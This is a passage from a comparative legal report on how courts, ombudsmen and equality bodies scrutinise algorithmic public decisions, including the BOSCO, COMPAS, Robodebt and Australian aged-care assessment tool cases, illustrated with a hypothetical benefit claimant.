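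A judge can also put questions to the authority. Dutch courts can set a deadline for an authority to supply missing reasons while the case is pending. Officials may use that time to think of a better reason than the one they had. German law therefore accepts only considerations the authority actually took into account, and English courts normally accept later evidence that clarifies a decision but not evidence that changes its basis. A Dutch court may annul a decision for lack of reasons but uphold its effects because the new reasons are good enough, in which case Ms Tramp would win her case but still have no licence.

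Lawyers sometimes have to question the people behind a program instead of reading its code. In *People v. Wakefield*, a criminal case that *Case 2* describes, the defendant wanted the source code of a program that had estimated how strongly DNA from a crime scene pointed to him. A New York appeal court rejected his argument because people had made enough of the choices in the process for his lawyers to cross-examine them. Ms A's lawyer could similarly question whoever set the threshold at 60. But no witness could explain from memory why a house move adds a certain number of points, because the software learned that number from past cases and nobody at the company chose it.

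The judge can appoint a technical expert or ask for independent reports. In *Case 3*, Anthony expects an English court might need such reports before it could understand the code that assigned Caius to his school. If the parties submit competing reports, the judge has to choose between them and may not be able to check either.

Under freedom-of-information law, by contrast, applicants don't need to be disputing a decision about themselves. They ask for a document that the authority holds, and can appeal if it refuses. A Catalan schoolteacher used this law after the authorities had rejected him year after year for a university admissions panel. He asked for the code that selected the members, and in 2017 Catalonia's independent information commission ruled that such code was public information. Ms A can use this kind of appeal to get documents, but not to have her benefit restored.

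### Reviewing the decision or making it again

A court that reviews legality usually annuls a flawed decision and sends the case back. The city may then reach the same result by a better procedure. A tribunal that decides afresh whether Ms A qualifies for housing benefit can look at her tenancy agreement, income and household. Errors in her score do no harm if the tribunal does not rely on the score.

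In England, a claimant can generally appeal to a tribunal against a decision that ends or reduces housing benefit, but not against a suspension. Ms A would therefore have to challenge the suspension by judicial review, where a court considers only whether it was lawful, or wait for the city's final decision.

Austrian administrative courts normally decide the case themselves. According to Zußner, such a court would act unlawfully if it simply adopted the algorithm's result. It has to establish the facts from its own evidence and give its own reasons. German courts can order an authority to grant a licence only if no other decision would be lawful. If the authority still has a choice, the court sends the case back. The German answer in *Case 2* adds that if the authority could not give reasons because its software was opaque, the court will forbid it to use that software for the new decision.

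A tribunal that can replace the decision with its own often does not need an explanation of the software. It may need one if the city offers the software's score as evidence, for example by arguing that people who score 66 usually turn out to have committed fraud. The tribunal then has to find out how often the score is wrong, or disregard it.

It also needs one when the decision depends on a comparison with other people. Papers about Caius alone cannot show whether he should have had a particular school, because someone else has it. Under German law he would have to show that he was better suited to the post than the teacher who received it, so the court would collect the ranking criteria, their weights and both teachers' performance records. Even then it would probably tell the authority to decide again, because assessing teachers involves a judgement that the court may not replace with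 its own.

Restoring Ms A's benefit would also leave one of her complaints unresolved. If the software selected her because she was born abroad, the tribunal could restore every payment without discovering this, and the city would keep selecting people the same way. A tribunal that decides cases afresh should therefore have the power to demand an explanation, although it will use that power less often than a court that reviews legality.

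### Whether a court can obtain source code

The specialists' answers for the two invented disputes differ most on source code.

| Legal system | Can a court obtain the code? | Conditions and alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | Generally not | The court can request it from another authority as official assistance, but not if it is an official secret |
| Germany | It cannot force a party to produce it | It can rule against a party that withholds relevant facts |
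| Netherlands | Yes, if the claimant asks in time | The claimant has to say why the appeal requires it |
| Italy | Yes | The claimant needs a direct and concrete interest |
| France | Yes | The law treats the code as an administrative document |
| Estonia | No order is necessary | The state publishes the code of its AI systems |
| UK | Yes | The court may hesitate to harm a private supplier |
| China | Possibly | The court weighs any trade secret against the public interest |
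| US | Probably not, if a company owns it | Documents or a general explanation are more likely if an agency built the system |

Austria's position is the most restrictive. Zußner writes that an administrative court cannot compel the authority to hand over the code, because no law gives it that power. If the code is already in the file, the court may still withhold it from a party to protect business secrets. Zußner justifies this by arguing that the code is not part of the legal reasons. The court makes its own decision and has to explain only why it reached that result in the particular case.

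This is a reasonable answer to a claimant who wants a correct decision, but it doesn't help one who suspects that the software treats a whole group unfairly. If an Austrian administrative court doubts that the software can produce the reasons the law requires, it can also ask the Constitutional Court to strike down the statute that authorises the software's use. That would protect everyone the software affects. But the administrative court would first need grounds for its doubts, and it might have few without access to the software.

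Access to code is also an imperfect measure of a court's power. The German specialists doubt that code alone would satisfy the duty to give reasons, especially for software that learns from data, and think the authority should have to explain which factors determined each result. A judge reading Rotterdam's code, described earlier, would have learned almost nothing about how the model weighed a particular fact.

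French law comes closer to what Ms A needs. On request, an authority must tell her how far the algorithm contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and their weights as applied to her, and the operations it carried out. In the previous section's example, this would reveal the 9 points for each house move and the 7 for being born abroad. However, the duty doesn't cover secrets protected by law, and the company would certainly invoke that exception.

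Dutch courts have developed a similar rule in cases about AERIUS, a program that calculates how much nitrogen a project will deposit on nature reserves. An authority must disclose, without being asked, the choices and data it entered for the particular decision. It must provide the program's standard data only if a party asks for them in time and, where possible, specifies which data it wants. In one AERIUS case the authority submitted about 1,500 pages of input data, so a claimant who makes a precise request also has much less to read.

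Sometimes the fault lies in the task that officials set for an algorithm, and a court can find it without seeing the code. In 2023 the Tallinn Administrative Court considered an algorithm that assigned pupils to schools. According to *Case 3*, the task that officials had set seemed to favour the schools' interest in an even distribution of pupils over what was best for each child. The court held that an authority remains responsible for the parameters it gives an algorithm and must correct the result if it sets the wrong task. Ms A's judge could ask what the city told the company to predict.

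### Italy's teachers and Spain's electricity discount

After a school reform in 2015, Italy's education ministry used an algorithm to match thousands of teachers with posts. It sent some high-ranking teachers to distant provinces, while lower-ranking teachers got posts that the others had wanted. The ministry answered a request for the source code with a description of how the algorithm worked. In 2017 the administrative court for Lazio, the region around Rome, held that the description was not enough. It treated the software as an administrative document, which people with a direct interest could inspect.

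Other teachers challenged the assignments themselves. In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, annulled assignments because nobody could understand how the algorithm had distributed the posts. It did not object to automation itself. In further judgments that December, it required that the people affected be able to check whether the results followed the law, which includes knowing the priorities and data the algorithm used. It also dismissed the supplier's interest in confidentiality, reasoning that a company that offers its software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with it. On that reasoning, the company that scored Ms A could not withhold its method from her on the ground that it was confidential.

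Spain's leading case took much longer. The state gives poorer households a discount on electricity, and ministry software called BOSCO checks who qualifies. The electricity company enters the applicant's data and sees a green or red flag, which it has to follow. BOSCO gives no reasons for rejections. Civio, a Madrid non-profit that monitors public institutions, heard from people who thought BOSCO had wrongly turned them down. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026) describes one of them, a widowed pensioner whose application was automatically rejected even though she qualified regardless of income.

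FSFE, an association that promotes free software, also reports that about 1.5 million households received the discount after the new checks, down from 2.4 million, while an estimated 4.5 million met the conditions. These figures show how many people an error in the program could affect, but not how many BOSCO wrongly rejected, because the rules had also become stricter and some households may never have applied.

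Civio asked for BOSCO's source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results, but not the code, and two courts upheld the refusal. In 2024, the second court accepted that publishing the code would help attackers reach the tax and social security databases connected to BOSCO. It also agreed with the state's lawyers that BOSCO was only a tool and that judges could still review each decision.

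The Supreme Court overturned both judgments on 11 September 2025 and ordered the state to give Civio the code. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) held that an explanation of the program's functions was not enough, because only the code would let Civio check exactly whether BOSCO followed the legal conditions for the discount. It added that the reasons for an automated decision lie in the program's parameters, and that automation multiplies any error.

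The state owned the copyright, but the judges gave this little weight because the state had created the program for a public task and not mainly to compete in a market. They also pointed out that disclosure increases the security risk for every program, so if that were a sufficient objection, nobody could ever obtain public source code. Civio could also sign a confidentiality undertaking or accept limits on how it used the code.

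The BOSCO case was easier than Ms A's would be. BOSCO was supposed to translate legal rules into code, so reading the code would reveal any mistranslation, whereas the company's software learned its own rules from data. The company also sells its scores and could argue that disclosure would help its competitors.

The Tribunal Supremo also stressed that no independent authority supervised programs like BOSCO, so the public had to rely on access to the code. A government might use this to argue that a regulator with full access makes public disclosure unnecessary. The argument would be stronger if the regulator had examined the program and published its findings.

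FSFE notes that the ruling sets a standard only for Spain. French courts have sometimes refused access despite a 2016 law that covers public source code. In the Netherlands, a man who wanted the code of the parliament's app for watching debates lost his case.

### Two American cases about secret scores

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned the use of risk scores in sentencing. Wisconsin police had linked Eric Loomis to a car used in a drive-by shooting, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending, which rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that he could not challenge the accuracy of a method that the company kept secret.

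The Wisconsin Supreme Court refused, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and public records that had gone into the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It allowed courts to keep using COMPAS as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It also required future reports to warn judges, for example, that the company did not disclose how it calculated the scores, and that some studies had questioned whether they classified too many minority offenders as high-risk. But a judge can't tell from such warnings how unreliable a score is. Checking the inputs didn't help Loomis much either, since he never learned how COMPAS weighed them.

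The teachers in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) had more success. The district rated them partly by a private company's estimate of how much they had improved their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low ratings. The company kept its method secret, the district did not check the scores, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce them. The district did not correct errors promptly, because correcting one teacher's score could have changed everyone else's.

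A federal judge dismissed the teachers' other claims but let them go to trial on the claim that the district had denied them a fair procedure, because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge said the company could keep its secrets, but if secret scores made a fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to stop the district from using them this way. In a settlement before trial, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

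The two courts may have differed partly because of how much depended on the scores. The Wisconsin judges believed the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, while a low rating could cost a Houston teacher a job. Ms A's case lies in between, because her score did not prove fraud but the city would not have investigated her without it.

### Insurance and hiring software in American courts in 2026

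In a current health insurance case, the legal claim limits the evidence. In *The Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (US District Court, District of Minnesota, 2026), patients and their families allege that the insurer used a program called nH Predict to refuse care after hospital stays. Their main surviving claim is for breach of contract. UnitedHealth had promised that doctors and clinical staff would make these decisions, and the plaintiffs say software made them. The insurer denies that nH Predict decides what it covers.

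On 9 March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to disclose documents about how the nH Predict program works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement. The insurer also had to identify the developers and the members of its internal AI review board, and to hand over performance evaluations and disciplinary records for the staff who recommended care. The judge included documents from 2017, two years before the insurer says it began using the program, so that the plaintiffs could see what had changed. A US Senate investigation had found that the insurer's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it adopted the program.

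The judge refused access to nH Predict's data, rules and source code, and to the medical guidelines behind it, because they were not relevant to a broken promise about who decides. This makes sense for the contract claim, because the code would not show whether anyone dared to depart from the program's prediction, though staff evaluations may. The plaintiffs would have needed the data if they had been claiming that the program made worse predictions for one group of patients.

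In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California case, four job applicants claim that Workday's screening software, which many employers use, discriminates against people because of race, age or disability. *Case 3* describes the case as a failure for the applicants, but its account stops in January 2024, and the applicants later revised their claims and continued.

*California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood) summarises an order of 29 May 2026 on what Workday has to disclose. The judge refused the applicants Workday's bias-testing data because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice, and American law protects such communications between lawyers and clients. The judge also refused them data about people who had applied to Workday's customers, because Workday had no right to demand that data from the customers.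 Some customers had told the applicants to get the data from Workday.

Workday did have to hand over the demographic reports it files about its own workforce. It uses the same tools in its hiring, so the reports might show whether it knew of differences between groups. But they are a poor substitute for results for everyone the software screened.

Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, recommend that companies put their lawyers in charge of bias testing so that the results stay protected from disclosure. If companies do this, courts will see less of the best evidence of discrimination. Ms A's city could avoid this by requiring the company, in its contract, to give the city test results as ordinary business records. The city should also secure a right to data on demand, so that neither the city nor the company can tell a judge to get the data from the other.

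Both cases were still unresolved in the second half of 2026. In *Lokken*, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to name the experts who would support their request to sue on behalf of all affected patients. In *Mobley*, the judge granted part of another motion to dismiss after the disclosure order, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) described the case as ongoing on 27 August.

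### What an English official has to ask and disclose

English courts can examine the use of a score by asking whether the official who relied on it made reasonable inquiries. This duty comes from a 1970s dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. A newly elected council wanted to keep its selective grammar schools and had little time to choose the pupils. The education secretary thought the plan unreasonable, partly because teachers were threatening not to co-operate, and ordered the council to drop it. The House of Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock, one of the judges, asked whether a decision-maker had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to find the information to answer it. The education secretary had not found out whether the council could manage without the teachers.

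Similarly, a caseworker who suspends Ms A's benefit because she scored 66 might not know how often people with that score turn out to be innocent. Huq argues that the more an official relies on an AI recommendation, the more likely the system's reliability is to become essential to a rational decision.

However, this standard is hard for Ms A to meet. The authority chooses which inquiries to make, and she has to show that no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough, not just that further questions would have been sensible. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the standard is strict enough for AI and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test can adapt, because what a rational official needs to know already depends on the circumstances.

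Craig's proposal would probably help Ms A more. Judges have little experience of what a competent official should ask about software, and under the existing test they may accept a supplier's brochure as sufficient. But a city that never asked for an error rate and suspended everyone above 60 should fail even the existing test. That test would be harder to apply if the caseworker had checked Ms A's tenancy and household independently, because the decision would then rest on other information.

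To prove any of this, Ms A needs to know what the city did. The duty of candour helps her because it requires a public authority in judicial review to explain its decision to the court fully and honestly, including facts that damage its case. An English judge said in 1986 that the process should take place with "all the cards face upwards on the table". Judges order disclosure of particular documents less readily than in ordinary lawsuits, partly because they expect authorities to volunteer relevant information.

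To be candid with the court, the city would have to say that it selected Ms A because of a score, which its letter to her never mentioned. It should also say what the caseworker saw and whether anyone had tested the software. If nobody had, the admission would support her argument that the city failed to make reasonable inquiries.

The duty of candour does not normally bind the company, and a city that bought the score without asking how it worked can honestly say that it doesn't know. Ms A could then ask for an order against the company, but she would face the difficulties that Anthony describes. Candour also depends on officials recognising that the software matters. A lawyer who regards the score as a routine way of sorting files may not think to mention it.

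### The limits of litigation

Courts usually examine software after it has affected people, often long after. Civio (2025) says it first asked for BOSCO's code in 2018, about seven years before it won. By then the transparency council that had refused the request had changed its policy and stopped opposing the case. *Towards transparency of automated decisions* records that Civio had already revealed significant errors in the program in 2019. An order to disclose source code in seven years would not help a tenant who owes rent this month. A quick hearing before a tribunal that decides her case afresh would help her much more, even if the tribunal learned nothing about the software.

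A judge also sees only the case that the parties bring. In Germany, Caius could challenge only his own assignment and that of the competitor who got his post, even if the algorithm had misplaced hundreds of teachers. A claim can also fail because control is split between organisations. *Case 3* describes an American doctor who failed to get a training post through a national matching algorithm and sued the hospital for discrimination. She lost partly because the hospital did not control the algorithm.

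A single case can still help other people. The Houston settlement protected teachers throughout the district, and the BOSCO ruling binds the Spanish state in later disputes about access. But someone must have the money and patience to litigate. Ms A might spend more on one expert's report than her benefit is worth in a year. A teachers' union supported the Houston case, and a non-profit brought the Spanish one.

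A body that wins its case may still have to pay its own legal costs. The Spanish courts that ruled against Civio had ordered it to pay costs. The Tribunal Supremo reversed that order but left each side to pay its own, because the law had been uncertain. Disclosure is a burden for operators too. *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* (Hilton, 2026) reports that the insurer asked for an extra month to produce tens of thousands of documents covering nearly a decade, which the plaintiffs' lawyers then have to read.

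Judges, like other reviewing bodies, can reduce these costs by starting with the least access that would settle the dispute. If the record of the decision about Ms A and a few test runs of her file are enough, the parties don't need to argue about source code.

Later claimants may also be unable to get the information that one claimant obtains. English rules generally let parties use disclosed documents only in the case in which they received them, unless someone reads the documents out in a public hearing. American judges often impose similar limits through protective orders. If Ms A obtains the software's error rates and the city then settles, a tenant in another city that buys the same score may have to go to court to request the same figures.

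## Ombudsmen

Ms A could complain to an ombudsman without knowing that a score existed. She could object that the city had stopped her benefit without good reason, and the ombudsman could find the score in the city's files. In England, the local government ombudsman usually declines a case if the claimant can appeal to a tribunal. Ms A cannot appeal the suspension of her benefit to a tribunal, so the ombudsman could take her case.

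Most ombudsmen have strong powers over public agencies. They can demand documents, question officials and often enter offices. Their powers over private companies are usually weaker. Ombudsmen can normally only recommend a remedy, so a city could reject a finding that it had treated a benefit claimant unfairly and keep her benefit suspended.

Because an ombudsman's findings are not binding, an ombudsman can work without formal hearings, and agencies have less reason to fight over every document. An ombudsman can also criticise conduct that was lawful but unreasonable. But ombudsmen depend on agencies answering honestly and taking their recommendations seriously, and Australian agencies have not always done so.

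### Robodebt

Robodebt was an automated scheme that Australia introduced about ten years ago to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. For example, someone might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other six. Spread over 26 fortnights, that income is A$1,000 per fortnight, so the person seems to have been earning while on benefits and to owe money. In July 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, found the scheme unlawful.

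The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australia's federal agencies, failed to expose the Robodebt scheme in three years of inquiries, according to Brookes in *Ombudsman armed with new powers to avoid Robodebt repeat*. *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Bill 2024*, a briefing for members of parliament by Fellows, gives part of the reason. The office could request information informally, with no penalty for a refusal, or serve a formal notice, which it was an offence to disobey. It never served a notice, and two departments gave incomplete answers and withheld key documents. The royal commission criticised the readiness of some staff "to conceal and mislead".

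The office therefore already had the power to obtain the documents. When an agency has an interest in defending its software, an ombudsman should probably request technical material by formal notice from the start, since a notice does very little harm to an honest agency.

The Ombudsman can also investigate without a complaint, which Australians call an own-motion investigation. In February 2020, the office notified the benefits agency of one into income averaging, according to a passage from the Ombudsman's report quoted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2021). In May, after the scheme had been running for years, the government announced refunds, and the investigation turned to how the agency was paying them.

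In response to the royal commission, parliament passed the *Oversight Legislation Amendment (Robodebt Royal Commission Response and Other Measures) Act 2025*, most of which took effect on 15 February 2025. Agency heads and their staff must now use their "best endeavours" to assist the Ombudsman. After giving written notice, the office can read and copy electronic records remotely, including those of companies that provide services under contract to an agency. An agency head or contractor who does not provide reasonable help commits an offence.

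The maximum penalty is 10 penalty units, which was A$3,300 for an individual when the Act took effect. A large company might rather pay a fine of about that size than reveal its model. The offence also does not apply if helping would pose an unacceptable risk to the security of the records or the system that stores them, though the defendant must produce some evidence of the risk. Fellows expects the new powers to make little difference to most investigations and to be useful mainly when an agency acts in bad faith.

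The office has since used its own-motion power more effectively. In 2025 it examined the automated cancellation of benefits under the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises job seekers who miss their obligations. The system did not reflect a change in the law, as the subtitle of the first report, *When the Law Is Changed but the System Isn't*, indicates. Austaxpolicy's *Commonwealth Ombudsman finds cancellation of income support payments under Target Compliance Framework* summarises the main finding, that the cancellations were unlawful. After a second report in December, the employment department accepted the recommendations addressed to it, according to the *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025). An ombudsman is well suited to finding such faults, because a lawyer can identify them without statistics by comparing the current law with what the software does.

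### The Integrated Assessment Tool

Since November 2025, an algorithm has decided how much government-funded home support older Australians receive. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, and the algorithm sorts the person into one of eight funding classes. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority.

The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), released under freedom-of-information law, describe three layers in the classification:

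1. The person's functional abilities, such as whether they can wash without help.
2. How well the person's needs are already being met, for example by a partner who helps them wash.
3. "Compounding factors" that make the person's situation more complex than that of others with similar abilities and support.

The government's Aged Care Rules set out the first two layers but not the third, which consists of regression equations, formulas that give each factor a weight derived from data. Someone with only the Rules could therefore follow most of the calculation and still not know why a person had narrowly missed a higher class.

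HelloCare (2025), a news site about aged care, reported that government guidance from May 2025 still allowed assessors to adjust the result. The department's guidance for November withdrew that freedom for continuing home support. Assessors could depart from the algorithm only to recommend certain short-term programmes or residential care. The software still had an override button, but the department told assessors not to use it to move someone from, say, class 3 to class 4, and said it would monitor overrides. A person who disagreed with the result had 28 days to ask the department to reconsider.

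The department's papers also include a review by the consultancy Taylor Fry of data from a 2023 trial with 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry did not examine the model. It mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a classification that would run alongside funding decisions without determining them, and it said its opinion relied in an important way on the possibility of a human making the final decision. It also advised running such a system for a period without any effect on funding. The full review gives much less support to a system whose results assessors cannot change than an ombudsman might assume from reading only that an independent firm had reviewed the trial.

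Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that families, assessors and advocacy groups made hundreds of complaints about the tool, and that requests for review rose nearly sixfold. Some families reported receiving less support after a reassessment even though the person's needs had grown. Others were afraid to request a review in case it left them worse off. The number of complaints may therefore understate the problem, although it doesn't measure how many results were wrong.

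### What the Ombudsman examined

When the Ombudsman began investigating in April 2026, people disagreed about the subject of the inquiry. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) reported, without giving a source, that the office was examining the complaints but not the algorithm. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), a statement by a charity for people with motor neurone disease, called for an examination of the algorithm itself. A week later, the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) described an investigation into "the use of" the tool.

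On 26 October, the Commonwealth Ombudsman published a report finding that the department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman objected that assessors could not change results they considered clinically inappropriate and that public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results. The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or measure how often people received the wrong one.

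The Ombudsman said the tool would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, a department official had written in an internal email that independent experts could scrutinise the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions are fair, because a regression equation, unlike a large neural network, is easy to read, but only for someone who has it. It is unclear from press coverage whether the office obtained the equations, but it did not need them for its main findings. The law and the department's guidance and published material were enough to establish that assessors had no authority to override the tool and that the public explanation was poor.

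The department defended the algorithm by citing the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had informed changes to it. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. A large number of assessments is also weak evidence of accuracy unless someone has compared the results with an independent judgement of what each person needed.

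The office could make that comparison without examining the algorithm. Suppose it drew 1,000 of 200,000 assessments at random and asked clinicians to classify each person without seeing the tool's answer. If they disagreed with the tool in 8% of cases, the rate across all 200,000 would probably be between about 6% and 10%, or roughly 13,000 to 19,000 people. Clinicians also disagree with each other, so the office would need two to classify each person to find out how much of the 8% was ordinary variation. The clinicians would also have to visit some of the people, because the files would lack information the assessor forgot to ask for.

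With access to the equations, an expert could recalculate past results, check that the software did what the department said it did, and see which factors left people just below a higher class. On 6 October, shortly before the report came out, the department published information about the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman welcomed this but left open whether independent specialists could use it to recalculate people's results.

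### The government's reply and the missing framework

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let the officials who approve assessments substitute their own decision when the result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department "noted" this recommendation rather than accepting it, and pointed to a narrower procedure for complex cases. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to begin in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of both algorithms, due to report in the first half of that year.

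The government's best argument against a general override is consistency. Aged-care funding is limited, and if assessors can change results freely, people with the same needs may receive different amounts depending on who visits them. But an override doesn't have to be unlimited. Assessors could be required to give written reasons, and the department could check whether some of them depart from the tool unusually often. Those records would also help improve the algorithm, because many similar overrides would suggest that it omits something important.

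The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) listed flaws in the tool among the causes of avoidable decline in older people. HelloCare (2026) reported that the opposition proposed a bill in June to restore assessors' discretion and require notices to explain how the tool was used. A Senate committee called in November for immediate legislation to allow overrides, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

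The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations. Recommendation 17.1 concerned a legal framework for automated decisions in government, and recommendation 17.2 concerned a body to monitor and audit those decisions. The table compares what the commission wanted with the position of people the tool has assessed.

| What the royal commission wanted | The position for aged-care assessments in late 2026 |
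|---|---|
| A clear way to seek review | People can ask the department to reconsider within 28 days, but a review can take up to 90 |
| Explanations in plain language | The Ombudsman found the public information inadequate |
| Business rules and algorithms open to expert scrutiny | The department has published some information, which may not be enough to reproduce results |
| A body to monitor and audit automated decisions | The government has not created one |

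The government never promised to carry out these recommendations in full. In 2023 it agreed to "consider" a framework, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) records a public consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 the government announced that the Attorney-General would lead the development of a framework for federal agencies, as Pollock (2026) reported in *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill in September to put both recommendations into law. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* noted at the time that the government had still not committed to transparency or safeguards.

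A more limited duty takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations will have to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their computer programs use and what types of significant decisions the programs make. If Ms A lived in Australia, such a policy might tell her that software used her address history, but not that two house moves had raised her score.

### Whether agencies follow recommendations

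Agencies accept most of the Commonwealth Ombudsman's recommendations, but implementing them is harder. The Commonwealth and ACT Ombudsman's *Did They Do What They Said They Would?* (2022) covers 77 recommendations from reports published between July 2019 and June 2021. Agencies had accepted 73 but had implemented only 32 by the time of the follow-up, or 44% of those accepted. They may have been partway through implementing some of the others. In a later follow-up, *Actions Speak*, agencies had accepted 69 of 75 recommendations.

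England's local government ombudsman reports 99% compliance with its recommendations on adult social care in 2024/25, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Complaints should be at heart of reform of adult social care*. This rate is not directly comparable with the Australian rate. The English ombudsman mostly settles individual complaints, where the remedy may be an apology, a payment or a fresh assessment. The Australian figures exclude individual complaints and come from investigations of how agencies work, where a recommendation may require new software or a change in the law.

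A city would probably agree to restore the benefit of one tenant, such as Ms A, if an ombudsman recommended it. But it would be much less willing to stop using a score it had paid for, especially if the ombudsman could not show how often the score was wrong.

### Which extra powers would help

Every ombudsman who examines automated decisions should be able to start an investigation without a complaint. People don't complain about software they have never heard of, and even those who know that something is wrong may stay silent. The English ombudsman found that people who arrange their own care make up an estimated 23% of care users but account for a smaller share of complaints. In 2026, a British review considered whether ombudsmen should be able to investigate systemic failures on their own initiative. The ombudsmen for Wales and Northern Ireland already can, while England's local government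 ombudsman generally has to wait for a complaint.

The usual objection to letting an ombudsman investigate without a complaint is that it takes staff away from people waiting for an answer. An office with a long backlog should use this power sparingly, but one investigation of a faulty program could prevent thousands of complaints. The power would not have stopped the Commonwealth Ombudsman from being misled over Robodebt, because such an investigation can still rely on incomplete answers.

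We can learn little about private suppliers from the aged-care case, because the department controlled the algorithm and the Ombudsman did not need to obtain it from a company. Contractors did carry out the assessments, under five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion, according to *Aged care single assessment system*, a page from Australia's national audit office. The remote-access power would be useful for examining how the contractors record people's answers.

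In Ms A's case, by contrast, the company has most of what the ombudsman needs. The Venice Principles would let the ombudsman only request its co-operation, whereas English law allows the local government ombudsman to demand documents from anyone who has relevant information. Australia's new power covers contracted service providers, but a company that only sells scores might dispute that it is one. A better rule would cover anyone who supplies software, data or results for a public decision, however they are described in the contract. It should be limited to material about that decision or system, so that the company does not have to disclose information about its other business.

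The aged-care case most strongly supports giving ombudsmen the power to test automated systems. The Ombudsman could show that the process was unreasonable but could not determine whether the algorithm gave people the wrong level of support, which is what families most wanted to know. Australia's new powers cover access to records, and "reasonable facilities and assistance" might include running test cases, but an agency could dispute that. The law should explicitly allow an ombudsman to run cases through the system, or have an expert do so, and should provide funding for it.

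Testing still depends on what people have recorded. In October 2026 the European Ombudsman issued a decision on recording experts' use of AI when they evaluate EU-funded projects. Such records matter because an evaluator can paste an applicant's proposal into a chatbot, copy the assessment and sign it. If the evaluator keeps no note of this, even an ombudsman with access to every file may find nothing to test and may not learn that the evaluator used AI.

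Making recommendations binding would go too far. Agencies would reasonably want hearings and appeals, which would make the ombudsman slower and more expensive, like a court. In the aged-care case, the main recommendation was for new legislation, which no ombudsman should be able to order.

Requiring agencies to reply publicly by a deadline would make recommendations harder to ignore while keeping the process informal. EU institutions already have three months to send the European Ombudsman a detailed opinion on a recommendation. Other agencies could have the same time to accept or refuse each recommendation, giving reasons if they refuse and a date for carrying it out if they accept. Merely noting a recommendation would not count as a reply. A year later, the ombudsman should publish what the agency has done, because the Australian figures show that much can remain unfinished after an agency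 agrees.

Three months is too long for a tenant who can't pay her rent, so a recommendation to restore someone's payments should have a shorter deadline, perhaps two weeks. Ms A could then keep her home while the city argues about the software.

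## Equality bodies and human rights commissions

An ombudsman asks whether a city treated an individual reasonably, while an equality body is more likely to ask whether the city's software selects foreign-born tenants more often than others. The city may not know. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) points out that indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage, can stay hidden from both the victim and the organisation responsible.

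Until recently, EU law gave equality bodies no specific powers to investigate discrimination. Article 77 of the AI Act now helps them obtain documents about AI systems, and two directives require member states to let them investigate. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission has had similar powers under national law since before these EU laws existed.

### Article 77 as adopted in 2024

Article 77 covers national public bodies that supervise or enforce EU law on fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler (2025), in *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, find it unclear whether this includes bodies that exist only under national law. They prefer a broad reading that includes any public body protecting a right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as a consumer authority. Each member state had to publish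 a list of its bodies by 2 November 2024, and Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler warned that states might interpret the article's description of these bodies differently. Greece designated four bodies, according to the digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2025), and Ireland designated nine.

Under the original text, a listed body could request any documentation that operators created or kept under the Act for the high-risk uses in Annex III, if it needed the documentation to fulfil its mandate. Such documentation includes the technical documentation that a provider must write before selling a system and the logs that the system records automatically. An equality body could easily justify a request for a fraud-scoring system's error rates for each group, but would struggle to justify one for the system's cybersecurity tests.

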